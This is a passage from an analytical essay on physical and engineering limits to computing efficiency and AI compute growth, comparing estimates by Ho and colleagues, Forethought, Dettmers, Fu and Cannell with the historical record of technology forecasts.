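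| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 | 0.6 | Laboratory circuits; an industry forecast |

Several of these values are judgements about engineering. The low value for switches, for instance, comes from a multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any time. The H100 has roughly ten times as many transistors per multiplication as such a design would need. The theoretical minimum voltage is 0.036 volts, but at that level a transistor passes only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues considered this impractical for complex circuits.

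If each quantity is set to the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Earlier estimates tended to leave out the wires, even though they use about as much energy as the transistors. The estimate for the wires is also more uncertain. Multiplying out the ranges behind it gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, although the paper prints an upper figure ten times lower.

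To combine the ranges, Ho and colleagues ran a simulation that repeatedly picked a random value for each quantity, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, and calculated the total energy. They also allowed for possible correlations between the quantities. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about half the result from the middle values, because the larger of the two energy terms dominates the sum in each draw. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the limit is probably between about 9 × 10¹⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule.

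The paper gives Landauer's minimum at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT rather than the correct kT ln 2. The error hardly matters, because even the lowest energy per switch in the table is ten times the correct minimum.

The estimate applies only to digital chips that store information as electric charge, erase bits as they work and keep memory separate from logic. It excludes reversible and analog computing, computing inside memory, optical connections, and engineered materials such as carbon nanotubes. A chip that used any of these could bypass the limit.

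For the chips it does cover, the estimate may overstate the achievable efficiency, because it includes only the short wires around the arithmetic circuits. Fetching one bit from a separate memory chip now takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, as much energy as 23,000 operations would take at the estimated limit. To get near the limit, a computer would have to reuse each number it fetches many times or have much more efficient memory.

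### From headroom to a date

The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. To compare it with a limit for 4-bit numbers, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as it does in simple multiplication circuits. On that assumption, a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement over the H100.

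At one doubling every 2.7 years, a 207-fold improvement from 2023 would take about 21 years, until 2044. The factor of five in either direction moves the date by about six years. At the faster rate that held until 2000, one doubling every 1.5 years, chips would reach the limit in 2035.

Comparisons with newer chips depend heavily on the choice of precision. Nvidia rates the B200, announced in 2024, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 9 × 10¹⁵ on 4-bit numbers, at 1,000 watts. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the B200 is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, slightly less than the trend predicts for the two years between them. Comparing the B200's 4-bit figure with the H100's 16-bit figure would make the increase look more than sixfold.

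Going from 16 bits to 4 makes the B200 only four times as efficient, but the conversion assumes a factor of 16. As a result, the chip's headroom is a factor of about 130 with 16-bit numbers and about 520 with 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit comparison is safer because it needs no conversion. It puts the limit 24 years after 2024, in about 2048.

Progress in manufacturing has been slower than the trend. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that the chipmaking process IBM presented in June 2026 is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than the company's 2021 process. At that rate, efficiency would double about every 6.5 years. AI chips have improved faster partly because designers have also found better ways to arrange their circuits. If those design gains ran out, a 520-fold improvement would take almost 60 years at the manufacturing rate.

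### Which limit to use

Some bounds are far looser than Landauer's. Hans Bremermann in the 1960s, and Seth Lloyd in 2000, used quantum mechanics to calculate limits on how fast matter can compute. A system with energy E takes at least h/(4E) to change from one state to a completely different one, where h is Planck's constant. A kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², which allows about 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps per second. Bremermann's limit for the same mass is about 10⁵⁰ bits per second.

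These bounds concern the energy a computer contains, which it need not turn into heat. Markov writes that the uncertainty principle rules out computing with zero energy. Bennett and Landauer say that the principle sets no minimum on the energy a computer uses up, even for fast switching. Both claims can be true if Markov means energy that the computer holds and recovers.

The table compares the limits for a 4-bit operation, assuming that an ordinary chip erases at least 30 bits per operation, the lowest number of switches in Ho and colleagues' estimate.

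| Limit | Energy per operation (joules) | Headroom above the B200 | Years at 2.7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 | 0 |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 520 | 24 |
| Landauer, 30 bits erased | 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.3 million | 55 |
| Reversible computing | No agreed minimum | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bremermann and Lloyd | Limits speed, not heat | About 10³³ in speed per kilogram | Not comparable |

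These limits are not much use for forecasting the next ten years. At the recent pace, chips would become about 13 times as efficient in that time, which would still leave them a factor of 40 below the estimated limit for ordinary chips. The industry's manufacturing plans, the cost of new factories and the demand for lower precision will matter more.

For forecasts about 10 to 30 years ahead, the relevant estimate is the one by Ho and colleagues. Forecasters should use its whole range, because the low end is only about 100 times the efficiency of the B200 and the high end is about 2,600 times. They should also estimate separately the probability that reversible chips, or another of the kinds the estimate excludes, will have replaced ordinary chips by then.

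Over longer periods, Landauer's principle can rule out some forecasts for machines that erase bits. A forecast that such a machine will use less than kT ln 2 of energy per erased bit is wrong, however good the trend behind it. Bremermann's and Lloyd's bounds are useful only for questions about what any civilisation could ever compute.

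## Computing for AI: limits in forecasts not yet settled

Building AI models takes enormous numbers of calculations, so a limit on computing may also limit AI. Forecasters count these calculations in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. Two forecasts from 2025 start from the physics of computing and reach opposite conclusions. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that AI is still more than 20 orders of magnitude from its limits. Ten months later, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do everything a person can), Tim Dettmers predicted that larger models would bring progress for one or two more years.

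### An estimate of 24 to 33 orders of magnitude

In a note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and colleagues measure progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how well the software uses it. A developer can double effective compute by running twice as many chips, or by finding a training method that gets the same result from half the FLOP. Davidson and colleagues consider how far software, chip design and chip production could each advance if AI took over the work. They leave out regulation and other human obstacles, and they call the note rough.

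| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | How they get the figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 5 to match the brain, then 4 to 12 more | Analogy with the brain |
| Chips of the present kind | 2 | A 200-fold gain in efficiency | An engineering estimate |
| Chips near Landauer's limit | 6, including the 2 above | 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, against 10¹³ today | Thermodynamics and a guess at the bits erased |
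| More chips, powered from Earth | 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy | Sunlight and a guess at AI's share |
| More chips, powered from space | 9 | A billion times the energy again | The Sun's output |

Gains from software, chips near Landauer's limit and energy on Earth add up to 24 orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's whole output would bring the total to 33.

Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule at room temperature. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, which Davidson and colleagues round up to 10 to cover intermediate steps. At 10 erasures per operation, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of today's chips.

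The principle is sound, but ordinary circuits erase more than 10 bits per operation. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers starts with 64 AND gates, one for each pair of bits. Each gate erases about 1.2 bits, so together they erase about 77 bits before any addition. A conventional design would therefore miss the estimate by about a factor of ten, and a circuit that reached it would have to do most of its computation reversibly.

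For energy, Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that AI uses 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. They suppose that this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures. Together, these give a 300,000-fold increase, or 5.5 orders of magnitude. If the economy captures about 20 trillion watts now, 3,000 times as much is a third of all the sunlight that strikes the planet. Collecting it would take perfect solar panels over more than half the Earth's surface. Physics limits the sunlight available, but cost and land use will determine how much of it people collect.

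### The software figure

More than half of the 24 orders of magnitude come from software, and that part of the estimate is not based on any law of nature. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning. They expected GPT-6 to take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, because they assumed that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If such a model learned about as much as a person, it would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain.

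They then ask how far software could surpass the brain. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Evolution searches blindly, brains have to meet biological constraints, and some people learn far better than others. For these reasons, Davidson and colleagues judge that better data and algorithms could add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17 with a midpoint of 13. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published a month later, gives 12 in its main text and 13 in its summary.

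Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since shown that strong models need far less computing than 10²⁹ FLOP. In December 2026 it reported that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The figure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which compares the company's models by how well they predict text. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

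Using 10²⁶ instead of 10²⁹ shrinks the gap to the brain from five orders of magnitude to two. The range becomes 6 to 14, with a midpoint of 10. This assumes that the 2026 models have learned as much as a top human expert, which Forethought also assumed of its 10²⁹ model. If they fall short, more headroom remains. The largest models may also have used more than 10²⁶. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the statement covers only most of the models, and considers 3 × 10²⁶ for one of the largest, which would raise the midpoint to 10.5.

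The correction changes the starting point but not the assumed limit. Thirteen orders of magnitude below 10²⁹ FLOP is 10¹⁶, and so is ten below 10²⁶. Forethought's central estimate therefore implies that perfect software could train an expert-level model on one H100 in about ten seconds. Its full range implies training times from a thousandth of a second to a little over a day.

No known law forbids this, but it shows how loosely the brain analogy constrains forecasts. The figure can also be read less literally, because some software improvements work only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to describe a technique that cuts training compute by a tenth at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Software could then improve the largest training runs enormously without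 making tiny ones work.

Effective training compute was recently doubling about every three months, according to Forethought. At that rate, room for 13 orders of magnitude of growth would last about 11 years, and room for 10 would last about eight. Software improvements alone would take longer to use it up, because the recent growth also came from more and better chips. Forethought thinks that AI doing its own research might eventually reach one doubling a day, which would use up either amount in little more than a month.

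Whether progress speeds up at all matters much more to that scenario than the exact ceiling. Forethought estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that software alone will speed up progress, and in one of its scenarios a rapid burst fades after three orders of magnitude.

### Dettmers's case for an early stop

Dettmers is known for methods of running AI models on low-precision numbers. He argues that people who forecast runaway AI treat computing as an abstract idea and forget that chips have to move data before they can calculate with it. Smaller transistors have made calculation much more efficient, but moving data has improved much more slowly. A chip keeps a little memory next to its arithmetic circuits and more further away. The larger memories are slower, even when they use the same technology, because signals have further to travel. Dettmers says a designer could easily put 10¹⁹ FLOP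 per second on one chip, about 10,000 times as much as an H100, but that memory could not supply the data fast enough.

Memory bandwidth already limits the H100. The chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but its main memory delivers about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it has to do about 300 operations for every byte it reads to run at full capacity. When a language model answers a single user, the chip reads each two-byte parameter and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. That is one operation per byte, so the chip runs at about a third of one per cent of its capacity. If it serves 300 users at once, it can use each parameter 300 times per read.

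Dettmers also thinks that the performance per dollar of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, stopped improving around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers could add only once, such as circuits for multiplying whole blocks of numbers, faster memory, and shorter numbers (16 bits, then 8, then 4). A 4-bit number can be halved only twice more before it reaches a single bit. He expects improvements in connecting chips into racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027.

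Finally, Dettmers argues that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Suppose that each step up in a model's ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, and that today's training run costs a billion dollars. If computing becomes ten times cheaper between steps, every step costs a billion dollars. If chips stop improving, the next three steps cost 10 billion, 100 billion and a trillion dollars, and the fifth costs about as much as the world economy produces in a year.

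The argument has real force, because an exponential rise in cost turns even a large budget into a few more steps. But its claims rest on different kinds of limit:

| Claim | Kind of limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signals take longer to cross a larger memory | Physical | Nothing travels faster than light |
| Extra arithmetic circuits would wait for data | Engineering | Depends on memory design and on how often software reuses each number |
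| GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully | Engineering | Covers only the designs and materials that engineers know about |
| The transformer, the design behind most language models, is close to physically optimal | Engineering | No law gives the least computing a task needs |
| Larger models become infeasible within one or two years | Cost | Depends on budgets and the price of chips |
| Robots will have limited impact | Cost | Data from the physical world is expensive to collect |

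The one physical limit in the table has no date. Dettmers adds that the difficulty of moving data grows with the square of the distance. The delay of a plain wire does grow this way, because its resistance and capacitance both increase with its length. Chip designers avoid this quadratic growth by placing amplifiers along the wire, which makes the delay proportional to the length.

The claim about GPUs is too strong, though progress has slowed. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 did about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and cost roughly $10,000. The H100 does eight times as many at the same precision for about $30,000. Performance per dollar therefore rose by a factor of 2.6 in five or six years, doubling about every four years.

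More recent evidence partly supports Dettmers. Nesov writes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, rather than the usual two times, so Nvidia was still relying on lower precision. Manufacturing is also still improving, as IBM's 2026 process shows.

### What happened to models in 2026

AI kept improving during the first of the two years that Dettmers allowed. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, not only to more computing.

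This counts partly against both forecasts. Forethought overestimated the size of the training runs, though its view that software could still improve a great deal looks stronger as a result. Dettmers had warned that data centres would become a liability if research improved models more than scale did. Research did contribute a great deal, but he had also expected new ideas in such a crowded field to bring only small refinements. His prediction that larger training runs would soon stop producing worthwhile gains remains largely untested, because so much of the progress did not need them.

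Dettmers (2026), in *dlab Open Source Week*, writes that AI agents have shortened year-long projects to weeks or sometimes days. He concludes that university laboratories with few GPUs will do the most exciting work of the next decade. This fits his doubts about scale, but it fits less well with the claim that progress needs exponentially growing resources, since agents make skilled labour, one of the main resources, much cheaper.

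### Fu's reply: chips that stand idle

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied to Dettmers within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers use only a small part of their chips' capacity, so better coordination of hardware and software could deliver the next tenfold gain. By his figures, training uses about 20 per cent of a chip's capacity, and inference (running a finished model) often uses less than 10 per cent.

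Chip utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent, so training at 20 per cent can improve fivefold at most. The best-optimised systems reach 60 to 70 per cent, according to 虎嗅网's *都在说缺算力，90% 的AI芯片却被「浪费」了？* (2026), which would make the gain about threefold. A tenfold gain in training would therefore need other improvements, such as newer chips or lower precision. Inference at 5 per cent could improve twelvefold by reaching 60 per cent.

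Fu and Dettmers are largely describing the same idle circuits. Dettmers argues that chips often stand idle while they wait for data from memory, and Fu argues that software can reduce the waiting. Fu helped to develop FlashAttention, which calculates a central step of the transformer in blocks small enough to stay in the memory next to the arithmetic circuits. It gives the same result but accesses main memory far less often. The chip moves data no faster than before, so this is a bypass of the memory limit. When the two debated in January 2026 on the podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Fu again answered the argument about GPUs by pointing to their unused capacity.

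Fu's argument about the next few years is stronger, because a threefold gain in training is worth more than one doubling of chip performance. But developers can make that gain only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list.

### Is the brain already near a limit?

Forethought's largest number depends on how far a machine could surpass the brain. Dettmers thinks human intelligence has already reached a physical limit. He argues that brains use so much energy that a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support herself and a child with a larger brain. Even if he is right, this is an engineering limit on animals that get their energy from food, and it does not apply to a data centre, which can draw 100 million watts.

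Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could rapidly become far more capable than people, estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can carry another signal. Yudkowsky considers the brain's software inefficient as well.

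In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Jacob Cannell replies that the hardware has much less room to improve. He estimates that the brain handles 10¹⁴ signals a second at its synapses, the junctions between neurons, on about 10 watts. Each signal therefore uses 10⁻¹³ joules. A millionfold improvement would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which he considers too little for a reliable device that erases bits and does a synapse's work. The estimate by Ho and colleagues supports him for ordinary electronics. At their lowest energy per switch, 10⁻¹⁹ joules would operate about three switches, but a bare 4-bit multiplication takes 30.

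Much of the dispute is about which limit to measure from. Cannell claims that the brain is close to a Pareto frontier, where a designer can improve one quality, such as energy use, only by giving up another, such as speed or size. A reversible computer might use far less energy, but Cannell expects it to be slow, large or sensitive to errors. Cannell agrees with Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky meant only that the brain is far from the limit for reversible computers. Cannell wrote the post partly to answer a critic known as DaemonicSigil, and says in it that the brain is neither close to that limit nor perfectly designed for intelligence.

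A more basic objection is that a machine can accept trade-offs an animal cannot, since the brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit inside a skull. Yudkowsky adds that a chip can perform a billion sequential steps per second, while neurons manage about a hundred, so some tasks should take far fewer resources on a chip. Cannell answers that a purely serial processor leaves most of its circuits idle, and that the best-performing AI systems run in parallel, as brains do.

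Nvidia's B200 uses 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules for an operation on 4-bit numbers, almost the same as Cannell's figure for a synaptic signal. But most synapses are inactive at any moment, and Cannell suggests that a chip that can't take advantage of this inactivity might need 10¹⁶ operations a second to match the brain's 10¹⁴ signals. By that conversion, the brain is about 100 times as efficient as a B200 and within a factor of five of the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate for ordinary chips.

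If the brain is near the limit of energy efficiency, AI could not get much more intelligence from each watt than the brain does, but it could use many more watts. At the brain's efficiency, 100 million watts would run the equivalent of ten million brains. At the B200's efficiency, the same power would still run the equivalent of about 90,000.

The number of chips per mind matters too. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* notes that some scenarios in which AI runs large numbers of robots would not work if each robot needed 10,000 high-end GPUs. Cannell's figures imply that far fewer would be enough, about ten to match the brain's 10¹⁶ operations a second and about 100 to match its memory traffic.

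Cannell draws two conclusions about how suddenly AI could improve, the first of which is about software. Evolution and human researchers have both arrived at neural networks, so he thinks a design many orders of magnitude better probably doesn't exist. If he is right, most of the 4 to 12 orders of magnitude that Forethought adds beyond the brain disappear.

His record on this point is good so far. In 2023 he estimated that training a human-level model would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic's figure for 2026 is at the top of that range, and Forethought's assumption was a thousand times higher. But convergence on neural networks is weak evidence about how efficiently a neural network can learn, and software still has room to improve within that design.

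The second conclusion has held up less well. Cannell argued that an AI could not retrain itself very quickly, because the world's high-end GPUs, which numbered fewer than a million in 2023, could together perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. Companies have bought many more chips since. By the end of 2025 OpenAI alone had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by 虎嗅网. Even at 20 per cent of capacity, that could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three or four days.

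### What holds back AI computing in 2026

In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency projects that, under governments' stated policies, data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase. The agency names delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as the main obstacles to faster growth.

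Doubling about every five years is slow relative to Forethought's factor of 300,000 for energy on Earth, which amounts to 18 doublings and would take about 90 years at that pace. AI's energy use is growing faster than that of data centres as a whole, so 90 years overstates the time, but the projection stays far below the physical limit.

Grid connections are the easiest of these obstacles to mistake for a shortage of energy. Energy itself is plentiful, since sunlight brings the Earth 1,000 terawatt-hours about every 20 seconds. But planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than the local grids can now support. Developers who cannot get power there are limited by transformers, transmission lines and permits.

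A packaging shortage more clearly reflects a lack of factories. Packaging joins the processor to stacks of memory on a shared base, with wires short enough to carry data quickly between them. Manufacturers know how to do this but need time and money to expand production.

Memory is harder to classify because it faces both a physical limit and a manufacturing limit. A signal needs a minimum time to cross a chip, and Dettmers is right that this affects how designers arrange a processor. The 2026 shortage is a limit on how many memory chips manufacturers can make. A forecaster who sees that memory is both slow and expensive could easily attribute both problems to physics, although new factories would lower the price.

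Finance could end the growth of training runs before any of these limits do. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), an August 2026 interview, discusses total AI spending of more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade, and whether the borrowing behind it could raise interest rates enough to cause a government debt crisis. It also describes computing power as scarce, with Anthropic and OpenAI able to outbid other buyers.

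If lenders withdrew, training runs would stop growing, producing the same flattening curve that Dettmers predicts from diminishing returns. As with disk drives, no one could tell from the curve alone which explanation was right. The price of computing would help distinguish them, because it should fall if buyers run out of money, whereas an end to chip improvement would not by itself lower it.

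## What separated the limits that held from those that fell

The table compares the main cases. A limit counts as held if nobody has exceeded it on its own terms.

| Case | Law | Limit or forecast | Main assumption | Result | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | Square-cube law | No useful machine for one person without a new metal or force (1901) | Larger machines keep the same shape and speed: gave way | Piloted flight (1903) | 2 |
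| Rockets, Bickerton | Conservation of energy | Explosive holds a tenth of the energy needed (1926) | The fuel has to escape too: gave way | Payload on the Moon (1959) | 33 |
| Rockets, Campbell | Rocket equation | Launch mass two billion times the returning mass (1941) | Slow acceleration on a wasteful path: gave way | About 600 times (1969) | 28 |
| Data transmission | Shannon's formula | Capacity of a given channel (1948) | Random, independent noise: held | Within 1% of the minimum power, simulated (2001) | 53 |
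| Telephone modems | Shannon's formula | About 36,000 bits per second (1994) | The network rounds the signal: gave way | 56,000 (1998) | 4 |
| Chip lithography | Diffraction | 1.44 micrometres (1977) | Depth of focus three times the resolution: gave way | 0.75 (1987) | 10 |
| Lithography, one exposure | Diffraction | 36 nanometres with water and 193-nanometre light | Two beams must pass through the lens: held | 38 nanometres | Still holds |
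| Magnetic disks | Thermal stability | 36 gigabits per square inch (1997) | Many grains per bit: gave way | More than 360 (2011) | 14 |
| Processor clock speed | Thermal leakage, switching power | 11.5 GHz by 2010 (2001) | Voltage keeps falling: gave way | Mostly 3 to 4 GHz (2010) | 9 |
| Energy cost of computing | Landauer's principle | kT ln 2 per erased bit (1961) | The computer erases bits: held | At least 35,000 times that per gate (2023) | 62 |
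| Computing for AI | Several | Progress from larger models for one or two more years (2025) | Present designs and budgets: undecided | Models still improving (2026) | 1 |

### Scope and inputs

The limits that held apply to every design, as Shannon's formula applies to every code. Forecasters can calculate these limits from only a few measurable inputs, without guessing what engineers will invent.

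But each of these limits applies to a narrowly defined quantity. The lithography floor applies to a single exposure, and chipmakers made denser chips by using two. Shannon's formula gives the capacity of a particular channel, and telephone companies got more capacity by changing the channel. A limit can therefore hold for decades and still be a bad forecast of what customers will be able to buy.

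The limits that fell depended on things people could change, such as the depth of focus chipmakers wanted or the number of grains in a bit. The change often came from outside the forecasters' field, as with wafer polishing and error correction on disks.

Henderson thinks lithography experts overlooked such assumptions because years of small improvements to one design had led them to take the assumptions for granted. She concludes that the life-cycle model, in which a technology matures and then runs out of room to improve, is better at predicting where firms will invest than where the physical limits are. The effort people put into improving a technology can also change. She cites research on home iceboxes and steam locomotives, both of which improved dramatically once electric refrigerators and diesel engines threatened to replace them.

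The people who forecast 11.5 GHz made a different mistake. They extended the trend in clock speed while the voltage reductions that had made it practical were running out. Kahng calls unthinking extrapolation "driving by the rear-view mirror". *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* compares successive editions of the semiconductor roadmap. The 2001 edition gave three reasons why clock speed could no longer double with each generation, and the 2003 and 2005 editions gave four. The planners didn't add the limit on chip power to these reasons until 2007.

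Some cases don't fit this pattern. The 60-millivolt limit on transistors is an engineering limit, yet mainstream processors have not got past it in more than twenty years. Landauer's limit has held, but computers use so much more energy than the minimum that no product has come close to testing it. Lithography with 157-nanometre light failed even though the resolution formula allowed it.

### Why early data do not show the ceiling

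Estimating the ceiling from data instead of unreliable assumptions rarely works until a technology is about halfway there. Suppose three technologies start at a performance of 1 and at first double every two years. One has no ceiling, and the other two follow logistic curves with ceilings of 10,000 and 1,000.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 15.8 |
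| 12 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 16 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 24 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |

After 12 years, the technology with the lowest ceiling is only 6 per cent behind the one with no ceiling. Real data are too noisy to show such a gap. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that the standard deviation of the yearly change in cost was roughly 15 per cent for solar panels and 40 per cent for memory chips. In the example, the gap becomes obvious only after about 20 years, when the technology with the lowest ceiling has reached half of it.

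While a technology is far below its ceiling, the ceiling hardly affects logistic growth. This makes the ceiling hard to estimate from early data, and even harder if the curve may not be logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a technology that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Even perfect data from before that point are consistent with every ceiling at least twice as high as the current level. Clock speed behaved much like this when it levelled off in 2004.

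Sandberg and colleagues also simulated the fitting. They took five noisy points from the first part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they had to estimate the growth rate as well, and 1.04 when they knew it. These averages make the method look better than it is, because the researchers started by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, a range centered on the right answer. A forecaster wouldn't know where to center the range. An estimate from a single set of data can also be much further from the truth than the average.

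Fitted curves also tend to put the ceiling too low. They usually place the midpoint close to the present, which implies a ceiling about twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020) describes a study of 35,000 fits to simulated data and warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow. Noisier data make this worse. *Forecasting* advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues likewise suggest treating an early estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth slows sharply from the start.

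Peak oil forecasts show what can happen when people ignore this bias. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. US production did peak in 1970, but shale drilling took it past that level in 2018. World production kept rising after 2000, and later forecasters repeatedly predicted that the peak was near.

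Curve-fitting is much more useful when forecasters have an independent estimate of the ceiling, because they then need the data only to estimate how quickly the technology is approaching it. This is a good reason to derive the ceiling from a law of nature where possible.

### How accurate technology forecasts have been

Farmer and Lafond tested how well simple trends predict the cost of 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. For each possible starting year, they calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years and projected it up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

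In their basic model, the typical error of a forecast is proportional to

√(τ + τ²/m),

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random shocks that add up over time, and the second from errors in the estimated trend. With five yearly changes, the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and nine times as large at 20 years. The model fitted the data better when Farmer and Lafond allowed a good or bad year to affect the next one, which makes the errors larger still.

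Farmer and Lafond's forecasting method includes no ceilings, so it should have greatly overestimated long-term progress if technologies often hit a ceiling within 20 years. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, although they had fewer data for those horizons.

This is some of the best evidence that a forecaster should not expect a trend to stop soon without a specific reason, but it has two weaknesses. First, Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because they had not clearly become cheaper over the whole period. That choice used hindsight and may have removed some technologies that stalled. Second, they studied costs, which can keep falling after performance has stopped improving. For example, transistors kept getting cheaper after 2004, while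 clock speeds hardly rose.

Another common method, the experience curve, relates cost to the total number of units produced instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so a forecaster who gets the same answer from both has learned little from the second.

Forecasts based on judgement have often done badly. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. According to Muehlhauser (2017), an expert panel later judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts accurate, while Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95 per cent to come true. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were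 correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Computing had a long, steady trend to extrapolate, which probably helped.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins counted a ten-year forecast as a success if the event happened within three years of the predicted date, and allowed a proportionally larger error for longer forecasts. Technology forecasts succeeded 37 per cent of the time. Across all subjects, forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16 per cent. Predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late.

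Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, which weakens the comparison between methods. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that the method and the number of years ahead made a significant difference to accuracy. But Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the work by Mullins, warns in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that such studies are hard to learn from, because many old forecasts are vague, forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and nobody knows how well a simple guess would have done.

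None of these studies gives a separate success rate for claims that physics will stop a technology. The closest is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which found that fewer than half of the predictions it examined had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change.

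### What the semiconductor roadmaps got wrong

The chip industry's roadmaps allow a closer comparison because they give numbers and dates. *International Technology Roadmaps* reproduces targets from an early US edition covering 1992 to 2007. The 2007 target for feature size was 0.10 micrometres (100 nanometres), but by the end of that year Intel was selling chips made with its 45-nanometre process. The 2007 target for memory chips was 16 gigabits, but buyers that year could get only one or two gigabits per chip.

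The same roadmap was therefore too pessimistic about lithography and too optimistic about memory. It assumed that memory chips would grow to 1,000 square millimetres, but manufacturers kept them about ten times smaller because small chips are cheaper to make. A 16-gigabit chip of that size was physically possible, but few customers would have paid for one.

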